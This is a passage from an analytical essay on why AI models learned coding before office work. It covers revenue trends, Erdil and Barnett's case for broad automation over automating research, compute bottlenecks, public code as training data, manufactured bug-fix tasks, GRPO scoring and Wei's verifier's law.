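The dates suggest that coding ability came first and that revenue then gave companies a reason to keep improving it. Revenue therefore explains the effort companies have put into coding since 2025 better than it explains how coding got ahead.

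### Whether spending is spreading to office work

If revenue strongly influences training, companies should train models more for office work once office workers start to pay. The first large test is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026. Cowork reads a user's files, operates their applications and carries out multi-step tasks, and the user doesn't have to deal with code. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Codex has also spread beyond programmers, who made up about 80% of its users in June.

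The comparison favors Cowork, because Anthropic was about nine times as large when it launched Cowork as when it launched Claude Code, and so had many more customers to offer it to. It is also unclear from the quoted sentence whether "adoption" means users or revenue. Even if it means revenue, the amount may be small for Anthropic. Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue about nine months after its preview. If Cowork did the same, that would be less than 2% of Anthropic's total.

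Office workers' spending seems to have grown more slowly than their use of these tools. Enterprise users without Claude Code spent an average of under $75 a month in the third quarter, when Cowork had been available for at least five months. A few of them may have spent heavily, but as a group they were not yet spending on the scale of Claude Code's heaviest users.

Cowork also depends on coding ability. Anthropic introduced it to bring Claude Code's engineering capabilities to other kinds of work. An agent that can write a short program to combine 40 spreadsheets may be useful to an accountant even if nobody has trained it in accounting. Cowork's success could therefore encourage Anthropic to train its models even more for coding, because the same skill would sell to both programmers and people in other jobs.

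Still, companies have good reasons to want office customers. PitchBook warns that Anthropic's dependence on coding would become a problem if that market stopped growing, and Claude Code's growth had slowed to 5.2% over four weeks by early August. Anthropic already advertises its models' office skills, announcing in February that Claude Opus 4.6 led GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks in finance, law and other fields. If office skills lag mainly because of revenue, they should improve faster as companies compete for these customers. If they still lag after several years of similar investment, office tasks are probably harder for AI to learn.

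## Would automating ordinary work pay better than automating research?

Office workers still spent far less on AI than programmers did in 2026, but ordinary work is a much bigger market than programming or research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett start from this difference in market size in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), the strongest case against the idea that research will be automated first. They argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs, and that AI will take over a large share of those jobs before it can fully take over research.

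They disagreed with the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all presented faster science as one of the main ways AI would benefit people.

### How much growth comes from research

American labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Much of this growth came from giving workers more equipment. Total factor productivity, which measures the growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, rose by about 0.8% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of that to private companies' research and development (R&D). Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research adds about as much again, because it makes up a quarter of R&D spending but has wider benefits. Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%.

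Investment in capital, such as buildings and machines, explains about half of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest. Spending in the United States is also higher on capital investment, at about $5 trillion a year, than on private R&D, at about $1 trillion.

The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett argue that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever the economy pays most for. They estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. If AI added 10% to all labour, output would rise by about 6%, compared with about 1.2% if it added 10% to R&D alone.

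The 20% figure may be too low, since growth statistics credit a new machine to investment rather than to the research behind it. Erdil and Barnett also try a much more generous assumption, that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, the effect of R&D would be only about half that of labour.

A bigger problem is that these figures cover all American R&D, from drugs to aircraft. AI research is a small part of the total, and an average over more than 30 years is weak evidence of what that research is worth to an AI company now.

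### Value to society and value to one company

A company that pays for research usually keeps only part of the benefit. If a manufacturer invents a cheaper battery, its customers pay less and its rivals learn from the design. Erdil and Barnett conclude that companies have less reason to use AI for research than the research's value to society would suggest, and that AI will earn most of its revenue outside research.

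This fits a company that sells inventions better than one that improves its own models. An AI company doesn't have to sell or publish a better training method. It can use the method to build a better or cheaper model, and then charge for that model in every market it serves. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing power, and its automated researchers find a way to do the same work with a tenth less. The company saves $2 billion a year for as long as the method stays useful. To make the same profit from bookkeeping at a margin of 20%, it would need $10 billion in sales. (The numbers are invented.)

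Companies that automate office work also fail to capture much of the value they create. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue is probably a small share of what their models are worth to users. They cite an experiment in which people valued chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them.

Erdil and Barnett's rule also uses total pay, which is the right measure only if there is enough computing power to do all the work. When computing power is short, as it was at Anthropic in 2026, a company would do better to automate the jobs with the highest pay per unit of computing power. If a researcher's job and a bookkeeper's job need the same amount, replacing a researcher who earns $1 million a year is worth 20 times as much as replacing a bookkeeper who earns $50,000. There are many more bookkeepers,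 but the company doesn't yet have enough computing power to do all their work.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it and partly because success would give them a major advantage over competitors. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who have a stake in the prediction but also know their companies' plans.

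Better research still has to produce something customers want. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate while broad abilities improve much more slowly, for example because other fields lack training data. A company in that position would have very productive researchers but little new to sell, which would make Erdil and Barnett's advice look much better.

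### Laboratory work and computer work

Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. A scientist's job seems to be mostly reasoning, which AI models are good at. To test this impression, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists for medical scientists, and marked those that require only language, logic or mathematics.

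Only 6 of the 14 tasks qualified, among them writing journal articles and applying for grants. Standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures was the only one of the five most important tasks to qualify. Several of the others involve toxic materials, tissue samples or equipment such as electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or complex use of a computer. They reason that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

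This argument is much weaker for AI research, because the experiments are computer programs. For example, a researcher can train two small models and compare their scores entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe AI R&D as mainly digital, with many clear measures of success. AI agents can change a training method and quickly test whether it helped, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. Installing chips and replacing broken machines still requires physical work, but researchers rarely do it.

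Erdil and Barnett also list skills that AI research does require, such as operating unfamiliar software, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a complex project on course for a long time. AI agents were poor at all of these in early 2025, but they have improved a great deal since, at least in programming.

However, an office assistant needs the same abilities, so this progress also brings the automation of ordinary work closer. Research may have an advantage because it can tolerate more failures. A laboratory can discard nine bad ideas if the tenth works, as long as the tests are cheap and somebody can tell which idea was good, but a payroll department needs almost every payslip to be correct. AI that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong could therefore be useful in research before it is reliable enough for payroll.

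### Whether computing power limits automated research

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI research could in principle speed itself up. Automated researchers might find a way to run more automated researchers on the same chips, who would then find further improvements. If progress depended only on researchers' effort, Erdil and Barnett think runaway progress would be about as likely as not. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips would have a very long queue of experiments waiting to run.

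How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power for research, K, and researchers, L, into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing power. If σ is greater than 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips by adding researchers. If σ is less than 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers increases research effort only up to a limit.

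Erdil and Barnett compare AI research with American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ for labour and capital is 0.7. At that value, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, ten times as many researchers would raise research effort to only about 2.4, and an unlimited number would raise it to about 5. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect that at this value, progress from software alone would stall before improving efficiency tenfold.

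They admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Their direct evidence is that, of the kinds of software they studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each increasing about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether clever researchers could manage with fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, so they measured how far the companies shifted towards it. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. In their second model, they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and σ came out at about 0,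 which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio of research computing to training computing never changed. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. A company could then learn more from the same chips, which would loosen the limit that Erdil and Barnett describe.

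Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, so they don't have to choose between the two models. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI model of a given ability needs, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from benchmark scores, a threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 7 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

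Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. When Claude Code launched in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Claude's score rose by about 16 points over roughly the same period, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

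Automated research could still be very profitable without runaway progress, but a shortage of computing power would make ordinary customers more important. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company needs chips more than additional AI researchers, and it can buy chips with money from sales or from investors who expect sales. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Automating office work could therefore be the best way to pay for automated research.

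### How the prediction has fared

Erdil and Barnett predicted that, "for the foreseeable future", AI companies would profit more from automating ordinary office tasks, such as browsing the internet and using commercial software, than from building "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoning models to assist researchers in fields such as biology and medicine.

Erdil and Barnett seem to have been right about that comparison. The large revenues that AI companies had reported by late 2026 came from coding agents, subscriptions and business use of their models, and there is no sign that tools for laboratory scientists earned anything similar. The companies have also built the sort of product Erdil and Barnett recommended, such as Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

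But coding agents came first and still attracted the most spending in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made automated research a central goal. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, who were predicting what would be profitable rather than what companies would plan, but their argument clearly did not persuade the companies.

Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to disrupt labour markets on a large scale before it could transform science or economic growth. So far, the clearest changes have been inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey may miss recent changes, and AI has not fully taken over research either, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the order.

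In April 2025, they launched Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, another former Epoch AI researcher. The start-up builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments for AI companies. Its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, but it began with software engineering. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize in August 2026, when the start-up had about 35 employees. Earlier that year, investors had valued the whole company at $500 million.

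Google was mainly interested in code. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By September, Google had completed a deal, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had reportedly moved to Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

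### Whether software engineering is ordinary work

How well the prediction has done depends partly on whether programming counts as ordinary work. Most programmers work on things like shop websites, payroll systems and phone apps. If that is ordinary work, a company that sells coding agents to their employers is doing what Erdil and Barnett recommended, and their prediction looks very good. It looks much worse if coding agents count as research tools.

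The same coding agent can repair a shop's checkout page or a failed training run, so whether it automates ordinary work or research depends on how people use it. Most paying customers use coding agents for ordinary work, and AI companies also use them for research. A bookkeeping agent has no such second use, so companies have a reason to work on code first, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that the rest of the economy is a far larger market.

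Programming is also only part of a software engineer's job. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predict that software engineering may be both one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and one of the last. They expect AI to write most code soon, while engineers spend more of their time deciding what a program should do, planning its features and coordinating with other teams. The profession survived a similar change when compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, took over nearly all the writing of those instructions.

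Erdil and colleagues would call software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with expertise in it. They think this will require an AI that can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and will probably happen after AI has taken over a large share of other office jobs.

This is a much stricter standard than the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, because a company could have an Automated Coder and still employ some engineers. Forecasters who disagree about whether coding will be automated before office work may therefore be predicting different events. AI research could likewise be mostly automated quite early and still need people for years to choose some of the experiments.

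## What training data exists for code and AI research, and what is missing?

Programmers had been publishing their work for years before Anthropic or OpenAI sold a coding agent, so AI companies could train models on an enormous amount of code without paying anyone to write it. AI researchers also publish a great deal, but mostly finished results, with much less evidence of how they decided what to try.

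### How much public code there is

Much of the world's public code is on GitHub in repositories, which hold a project's files and a history of every change. A saved change is called a commit, and a proposal to add changes to a project is called a pull request. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before, and that projects accepted 1.3 billion pull requests. Contributions to public open-source projects came to 2.5 billion. The commit and pull request totals are less useful as a guide to training data because, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes, they generally include private repositories.

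AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September, up from 17% in March, and GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Code written by a model may be less useful for training the next one than code written by a person, since the first model could already write it. But agents' pull requests go through the same review as people's, so the data still includes which drafts each project accepted.

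The best-known open collection of code for training is The Stack. It grew from 6.4 terabytes in 2022 to 67.5 in its second version in 2024, and the third version has 113.7, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. Hugging Face, which publishes the third version, describes it as a copy of 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025. The part prepared for training has about 4.9 trillion tokens, as much text as nearly 40 million novels of 100,000 words (about 130,000 tokens) each.

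The training part grew about ninefold from 550 billion tokens between the second and third versions, while the raw collection grew by only about 70%. (*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives a higher figure of about 900 billion for the second version.) Most of the increase therefore probably came from keeping more of the collected code rather than from programmers writing more.

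Ordinary web pages also contain code, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a collection of 428 billion tokens from such pages. The main gap is companies' private software. *CIDR* (2026) notes that the major code datasets draw only on public repositories, so they lack most of the software that runs inside banks and factories. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel say they believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get another private repository for training.

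### What a repository records

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer fixes the faulty line and adds a test that creates an appointment on that date. A colleague asks what will happen in 2100, which is not a leap year, and the programmer corrects the fix. The repository keeps the bug report, the code before and after, the colleague's question and the test, while a programming textbook would probably print only the finished code.

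Alibaba's Qwen team uses such records to train models to repair software. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team takes the problem description from the bug report, restores the code to its state before the fix, and adds other project files so that the model has to find the fault. The model then learns to write the programmer's change. The team also used about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories and found that they helped more than separate files did, presumably because real changes often involve several files.

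Developers can turn a single pull request into several training tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes turning bug fixes into test-writing tasks and adding more bugs to make repairs harder. Developers can also generate more training text from existing code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on real code together with machine-written reviews, questions and answers, alternative versions, explanatory dialogues and translations into other programming languages.

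Tasks that a model can attempt and run are much scarcer than text. To use a pull request for reinforcement learning (RL), a company needs a working copy of the project, including the right versions of the software it depends on. It also needs tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks (less than 5%). *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 that come with installation instructions. The paper still describes a shortage of such tasks as a constraint on RL.

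### Manufacturing more coding tasks

One way around the shortage is to break working software deliberately. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 popular Python projects. An AI agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person spent about eight minutes checking the setup. The researchers then created faults in five ways.

| Method | Share of faults that broke a test | Tasks produced |
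|---|---|---|
| Ask a model to put a mistake into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| Change the code by a fixed rule, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| Combine several faults | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| Ask a model to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| Ask a model to undo a real pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

After inserting a fault, the researchers ran the project's tests and kept the fault only if a previously passing test failed. About half of the faults met this condition. The others were useless for training, because no test would have shown whether a model had repaired them. A language model could write a realistic bug report for each remaining fault from the change, a failing test and the error message. Every task has at least one solution, since the original code worked.

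Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That covered bug reports for only 10,000 tasks, at about 2.5 cents each. Reports for the rest would have added roughly $1,000, bringing the cost to about 5 cents per task. By comparison, an imitation website on which an agent can practise ordering food costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, although one website can support many tasks.

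To test whether the tasks were useful, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt some of them, then trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,016 of its successful attempts. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, rose by 33 points to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same agent software. Manufactured tasks can therefore help transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, but this experiment doesn't show that they can improve the strongest models. The Qwen team later used similar methods to make about 800,000 tasks for RL and earlier stages of training.

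Artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make. In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a general model asked to write a bug tends to repeat familiar kinds. They therefore reversed 13,407 real fixes from 688 projects and used them to train a model to turn correct code into faulty code. Three software engineers compared the results with real bugs and, for the better of two versions, judged the artificial bug more likely to occur in real work 61% of the time. Four coding agents solved between 17% and 37% of the resulting tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Even this method depends on public records of bugs that real programmers have fixed.

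A large collection of tasks can contain many flawed ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of tasks from real projects. After the researchers had removed tasks with obvious problems, 97 of the 512 tasks in one sample were flawed. Companies also pay people to write tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set of 1,700 tasks written by experts at the data supplier Surge AI. Developers can combine all these sources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists tasks from the developer's own pipeline, from suppliers and from seven open collections, including SWE-smith.

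### What AI researchers publish

AI researchers publish papers on arXiv, a free online archive, and often release their code and trained models. Much of this ends up in training data. The open dataset *MixtureVitae* (2025) includes arXiv papers, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists notebooks from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, among its training data. *OctoLong* (2026) adds about 180,000 samples of scientific code from 178 research topics.

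There is far less text in AI papers than in code. Even a million papers of 10,000 words each would come to about 13 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the training part of The Stack's third version. But the code for AI experiments is mostly ordinary Python in ordinary repositories. A model trained on GitHub can learn how people load data, set up a training run and fix it when it crashes. Public data therefore cover machine-learning engineering fairly well, at least for the methods used outside the leading companies.

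Technical reports cover research judgement much less well, because they usually compress months of work into a few pages. The Qwen team, for example, had a model rewrite web pages as clean text before training on them. Its report shows that this step raised scores from 54 to 63 on one coding benchmark and from 57 to 59 on another. The team also tried rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia, but this sometimes introduced invented references. The report covers that failure in a couple of sentences, with no scores, and doesn't explain how often it happened or why the team thought the idea was worth trying.

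Training logs would fill in some of the missing detail. In 2022 Meta published the logbook for its OPT-175B model, in which engineers recorded crashes, restarts and changes to settings. Companies rarely publish such logs for their best models.

### Nursing and management

Nurses and managers leave far fewer public records of their work than programmers do. A nurse may notice that a patient is breathing faster than an hour ago, check the drip and decide to call a doctor. The hospital's confidential notes will probably contain a few measurements and the time of the call, but they may leave out what made the nurse worry. *MixtureVitae* includes medical research from the PubMed database, but research papers describe treatments and results more than they describe a shift on a ward.

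A manager may spend a month persuading two departments to share a budget, mostly in private conversations. Any emails and minutes stay inside the company. Outsiders might see the result in the company's accounts, but only mixed with the results of hundreds of other decisions. Nobody will know what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently.

Practice tasks are also harder to create for these jobs. A researcher can copy a Python project, introduce a bug and run it again, but cannot do the same with a hospital ward or a sales department. A simulation might help, but someone would have to build it and decide how the simulated patients or staff should react.

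AI companies can buy some of the missing data. Kourabi and Patel report that the companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contracting firms to devise tasks, write expected answers and decide how to score responses. Suppliers also build versions of accounting and medical-records software for training AI. The amount of training data in a field depends partly on how much companies have spent on it, so a shortage in 2026 may reflect the low priority companies gave the field as well as a lack of records.

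Programming had an advantage before that spending began, because public repositories already contained problems, solutions and tests that programmers had created for their own reasons. This helps explain why coding ability came before the revenue.

### What is missing from AI research

Failed experiments are the largest gap in the public record of AI research. A researcher who tries 30 ideas may write a paper about the one that worked, and a model that reads the paper will learn nothing about the other 29. It may also overestimate how often ideas succeed. Suppose one idea in ten works, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in twenty. About 69% of published ideas would then be successes, and a model that estimated the success rate from them would approve far too many experiments.

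Software projects lose information too, but they keep more records of their failures. Bug reports, rejected pull requests and reviewers' comments can remain in a repository's history, along with the change that finally worked.

Papers also tend to leave out the reasons for decisions. A researcher might drop a promising experiment because it would occupy 500 chips for a week, or because a colleague saw something similar fail at another company. Research judgement consists largely of such choices. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka writes that large research projects contain much work that does not fit any neat category of task, so it is hard even to list what a training set should include.

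Leading companies also keep much of their best code and many of their results secret. Their staff know which methods still work when a model is a hundred times larger because the companies have paid for the tests, which academics can seldom afford. A model trained on public papers may therefore learn a good deal about small experiments but much less about the research that leading companies would most like to automate.

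### Recording researchers and customers

A company can collect the missing data by recording its own staff. Paleka argues this is feasible because researchers do much of their work by typing. A recording could include the results a researcher was looking at, the command they typed next, the code they changed and the message they sent to a colleague. The company could then train a model to predict each action from what came before it, much as models learn to predict text in pretraining. Unlike a paper, the recording would include failed runs and runs the researcher stopped early.

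A model trained only to imitate researchers would repeat their mistakes. To train it to make better choices than they did, a company would also have to link each decision to its result. Paleka expects companies to attempt this with RL on the whole process, from idea to code, experiment and result.

Coding agents make such records easier to collect, because researchers now write many of their instructions and corrections as text. For example, OpenAI's staff often have to step in during longer tasks. Each intervention could become a training example that shows what the agent was doing and what an expert wanted instead.

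There is less public evidence about what companies do with records like these. Paleka says companies can record researchers but gives no evidence that any do. The Qwen report says its fine-tuning data include material "accumulated from internal research and development", with a focus on alignment and safety, but doesn't say whether this means recordings of staff at work. *Change2Task* (2026) describes an industrial project that made 1,000 tasks from private pull requests and used 500 of them to evaluate four models. This shows that a company can turn its private code history into tasks, though evaluating models on tasks is different from training on them.

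Customers' coding sessions are another source of training data. Kourabi and Patel say carefully selected user data helped Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models with far less money than the leading AI companies. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts whose settings allowed it. The change did not cover business accounts or customers who pay for direct access to the model, so it left out much of the private industrial code that public datasets also lack.

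Customers' sessions help improve a coding agent, but they contain little about how to choose an AI experiment. A company depends mainly on its own researchers for that.

Even a complete record of researchers' work would contain few examples of the most important decisions. In a hypothetical company where 1,000 researchers each ran ten experiments a week, the record would grow by about half a million experiments a year, roughly ten times the number of tasks in SWE-smith. But the company might train only two or three very large models in that time. Each would combine dozens of new methods, so it would be hard to tell which had been worth including.

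## Why does automatic checking make coding easier to train?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a person or a computer has to score every attempt the model makes. For many programming tasks, a computer can do this in seconds at almost no cost. Researchers call this kind of automatic score a verifiable reward.

### One bug, eight attempts

To turn the calendar program's 29 February crash into an RL task, a developer puts the unrepaired project in a container, a sealed-off working copy that a company can duplicate thousands of times. The model receives the bug report and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, but it doesn't see the tests that will decide its score.

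The model then makes, say, eight separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. In one attempt it might set the date to 29 February and reproduce the crash. In another it might immediately edit the first file that mentions dates. After each attempt, the computer runs the hidden tests. The attempt scores 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass, and 0 otherwise.

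Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others in the group. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt a weight by subtracting the mean from its score and dividing by the standard deviation:

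- for a pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for a failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

For every token in an attempt, the training procedure calculates which small changes to the model's numbers would make that token more likely. It multiplies these changes by the attempt's weight, averages them over the eight attempts and adjusts the model slightly. The model becomes more likely to make the choices in the passing attempts, which have positive weights, and less likely to make those in the failures, which have negative weights.

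Suppose the model reproduced the crash before editing in both passing attempts and one failure, and started editing immediately in the other five failures. Reproducing the crash first then has a total weight of about +2.9, and editing first has about −2.9. Training on these attempts makes the model a little more likely to reproduce the next crash before editing, although nobody has told it that this is good practice.

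The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If the model opened an irrelevant file in a passing attempt, it becomes more likely to do so again. Over thousands of tasks, such steps should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should mostly cancel out. Lucky successes are a more persistent problem. If only one attempt in eight passes, its weight rises to about +2.65, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the attempt gets this large weight even if it passed by chance.

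### When the model learns nothing

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, and GRPO does not favor any attempt over another. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of the update is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the contrast between the passing and failing attempts. The standard deviation is highest, at 0.5, when half the attempts pass, and it is zero when they all get the same score.

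If the model passes each attempt with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all pass or all fail, so that it learns nothing, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That chance is about 10% for a task it passes a quarter of the time, and 85% for a task it passes one time in fifty. Making 64 attempts lowers the 85% to about 27%, but the company pays for eight times as much computing power.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using records of how often a small model solved each one. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would have taught the model nothing. More attempts would not have helped with the 11% that the model had always or never solved in 64 attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) calls it wasteful to give every question eight attempts, since an easy question needs only two to four and a hard one may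 need more than eight.

Companies therefore want tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model they are training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and suppliers of training environments for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026. Several wanted the model to pass a task in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One researcher suggested dropping a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

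This also means that RL works only if the model already has some ability. A model that had never been trained on Python would fail every attempt at the calendar bug and learn nothing from them. Pretraining on the huge supply of public code makes the first few successes possible.

### What scoring by hand would cost

Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. If the model made eight attempts at each task and a programmer took 20 minutes to judge each attempt, judging all of the roughly 197,000 attempts would take about 33 years of full-time work. Automatic checks can run in parallel on many computers, and some companies can run more than 10,000 environments at the same time.

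Someone still has to write the tests, but the same tests can then score any number of attempts. A teacher marking essays has to read each one, and reading the first carefully saves little time on the second.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this advantage into a general rule. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a new diet in a moment, but testing it might take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

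Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through checking at the same time.
4. The score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank solutions, rather than only accept or reject them.

The table applies the list to four tasks. In the second, the model has to speed up the training code for a small language model without making the trained model worse.

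| Property | Bug fix | Machine-learning speed-up | Legal brief | Choice of research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | High if the tests are good | High | Partial, since lawyers differ on strategy | Low until the results are in |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes | Minutes or hours | Hours for a lawyer, months for a court | Months or years |
| Many at once | Yes | Yes, with enough chips | Only with many lawyers or an AI judge | Rarely, since each needs its own experiments |
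| Accuracy of score | Good, but tests have gaps | Good if the trained model is also tested | Weak, since a good brief can lose | Weak, since luck and execution matter |
| Ranking | Limited | Excellent | Rough | Rough, and only afterwards |

Speed-ups take longer to check than bug fixes but are easier to rank, because a threefold speed-up is better than a twofold one. Machine-learning engineering therefore suits RL almost as well as ordinary programming does. Choosing a research direction is poorly suited to RL in nearly every respect. A company that spends a year on one approach may find out how well it worked, but will seldom learn how the approaches it rejected would have done.

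The legal brief falls between these extremes because a computer can check parts of it. A program can check whether the cited cases exist and whether the quotations match. For the rest, a company can pay lawyers to write a rubric listing the points a good brief should cover, then have another model score each attempt against it. This makes scoring fast, but a brief that mentions every point may score well even if it is unpersuasive.

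Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. A list of solved benchmarks will therefore contain few hard-to-check tasks whether or not AI can do them, so it is weak evidence that AI solved these benchmarks because they were easy to check.

Easy checking is also not enough to make a task trainable. A computer can check the factors of a 600-digit number in a fraction of a second by multiplying them, but a model that never finds the factors will score 0 on every attempt. Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and it can't be used to predict which tasks those are. It is more useful for explaining why models improved quickly at coding once they could do some of it.

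### The market for RL environments

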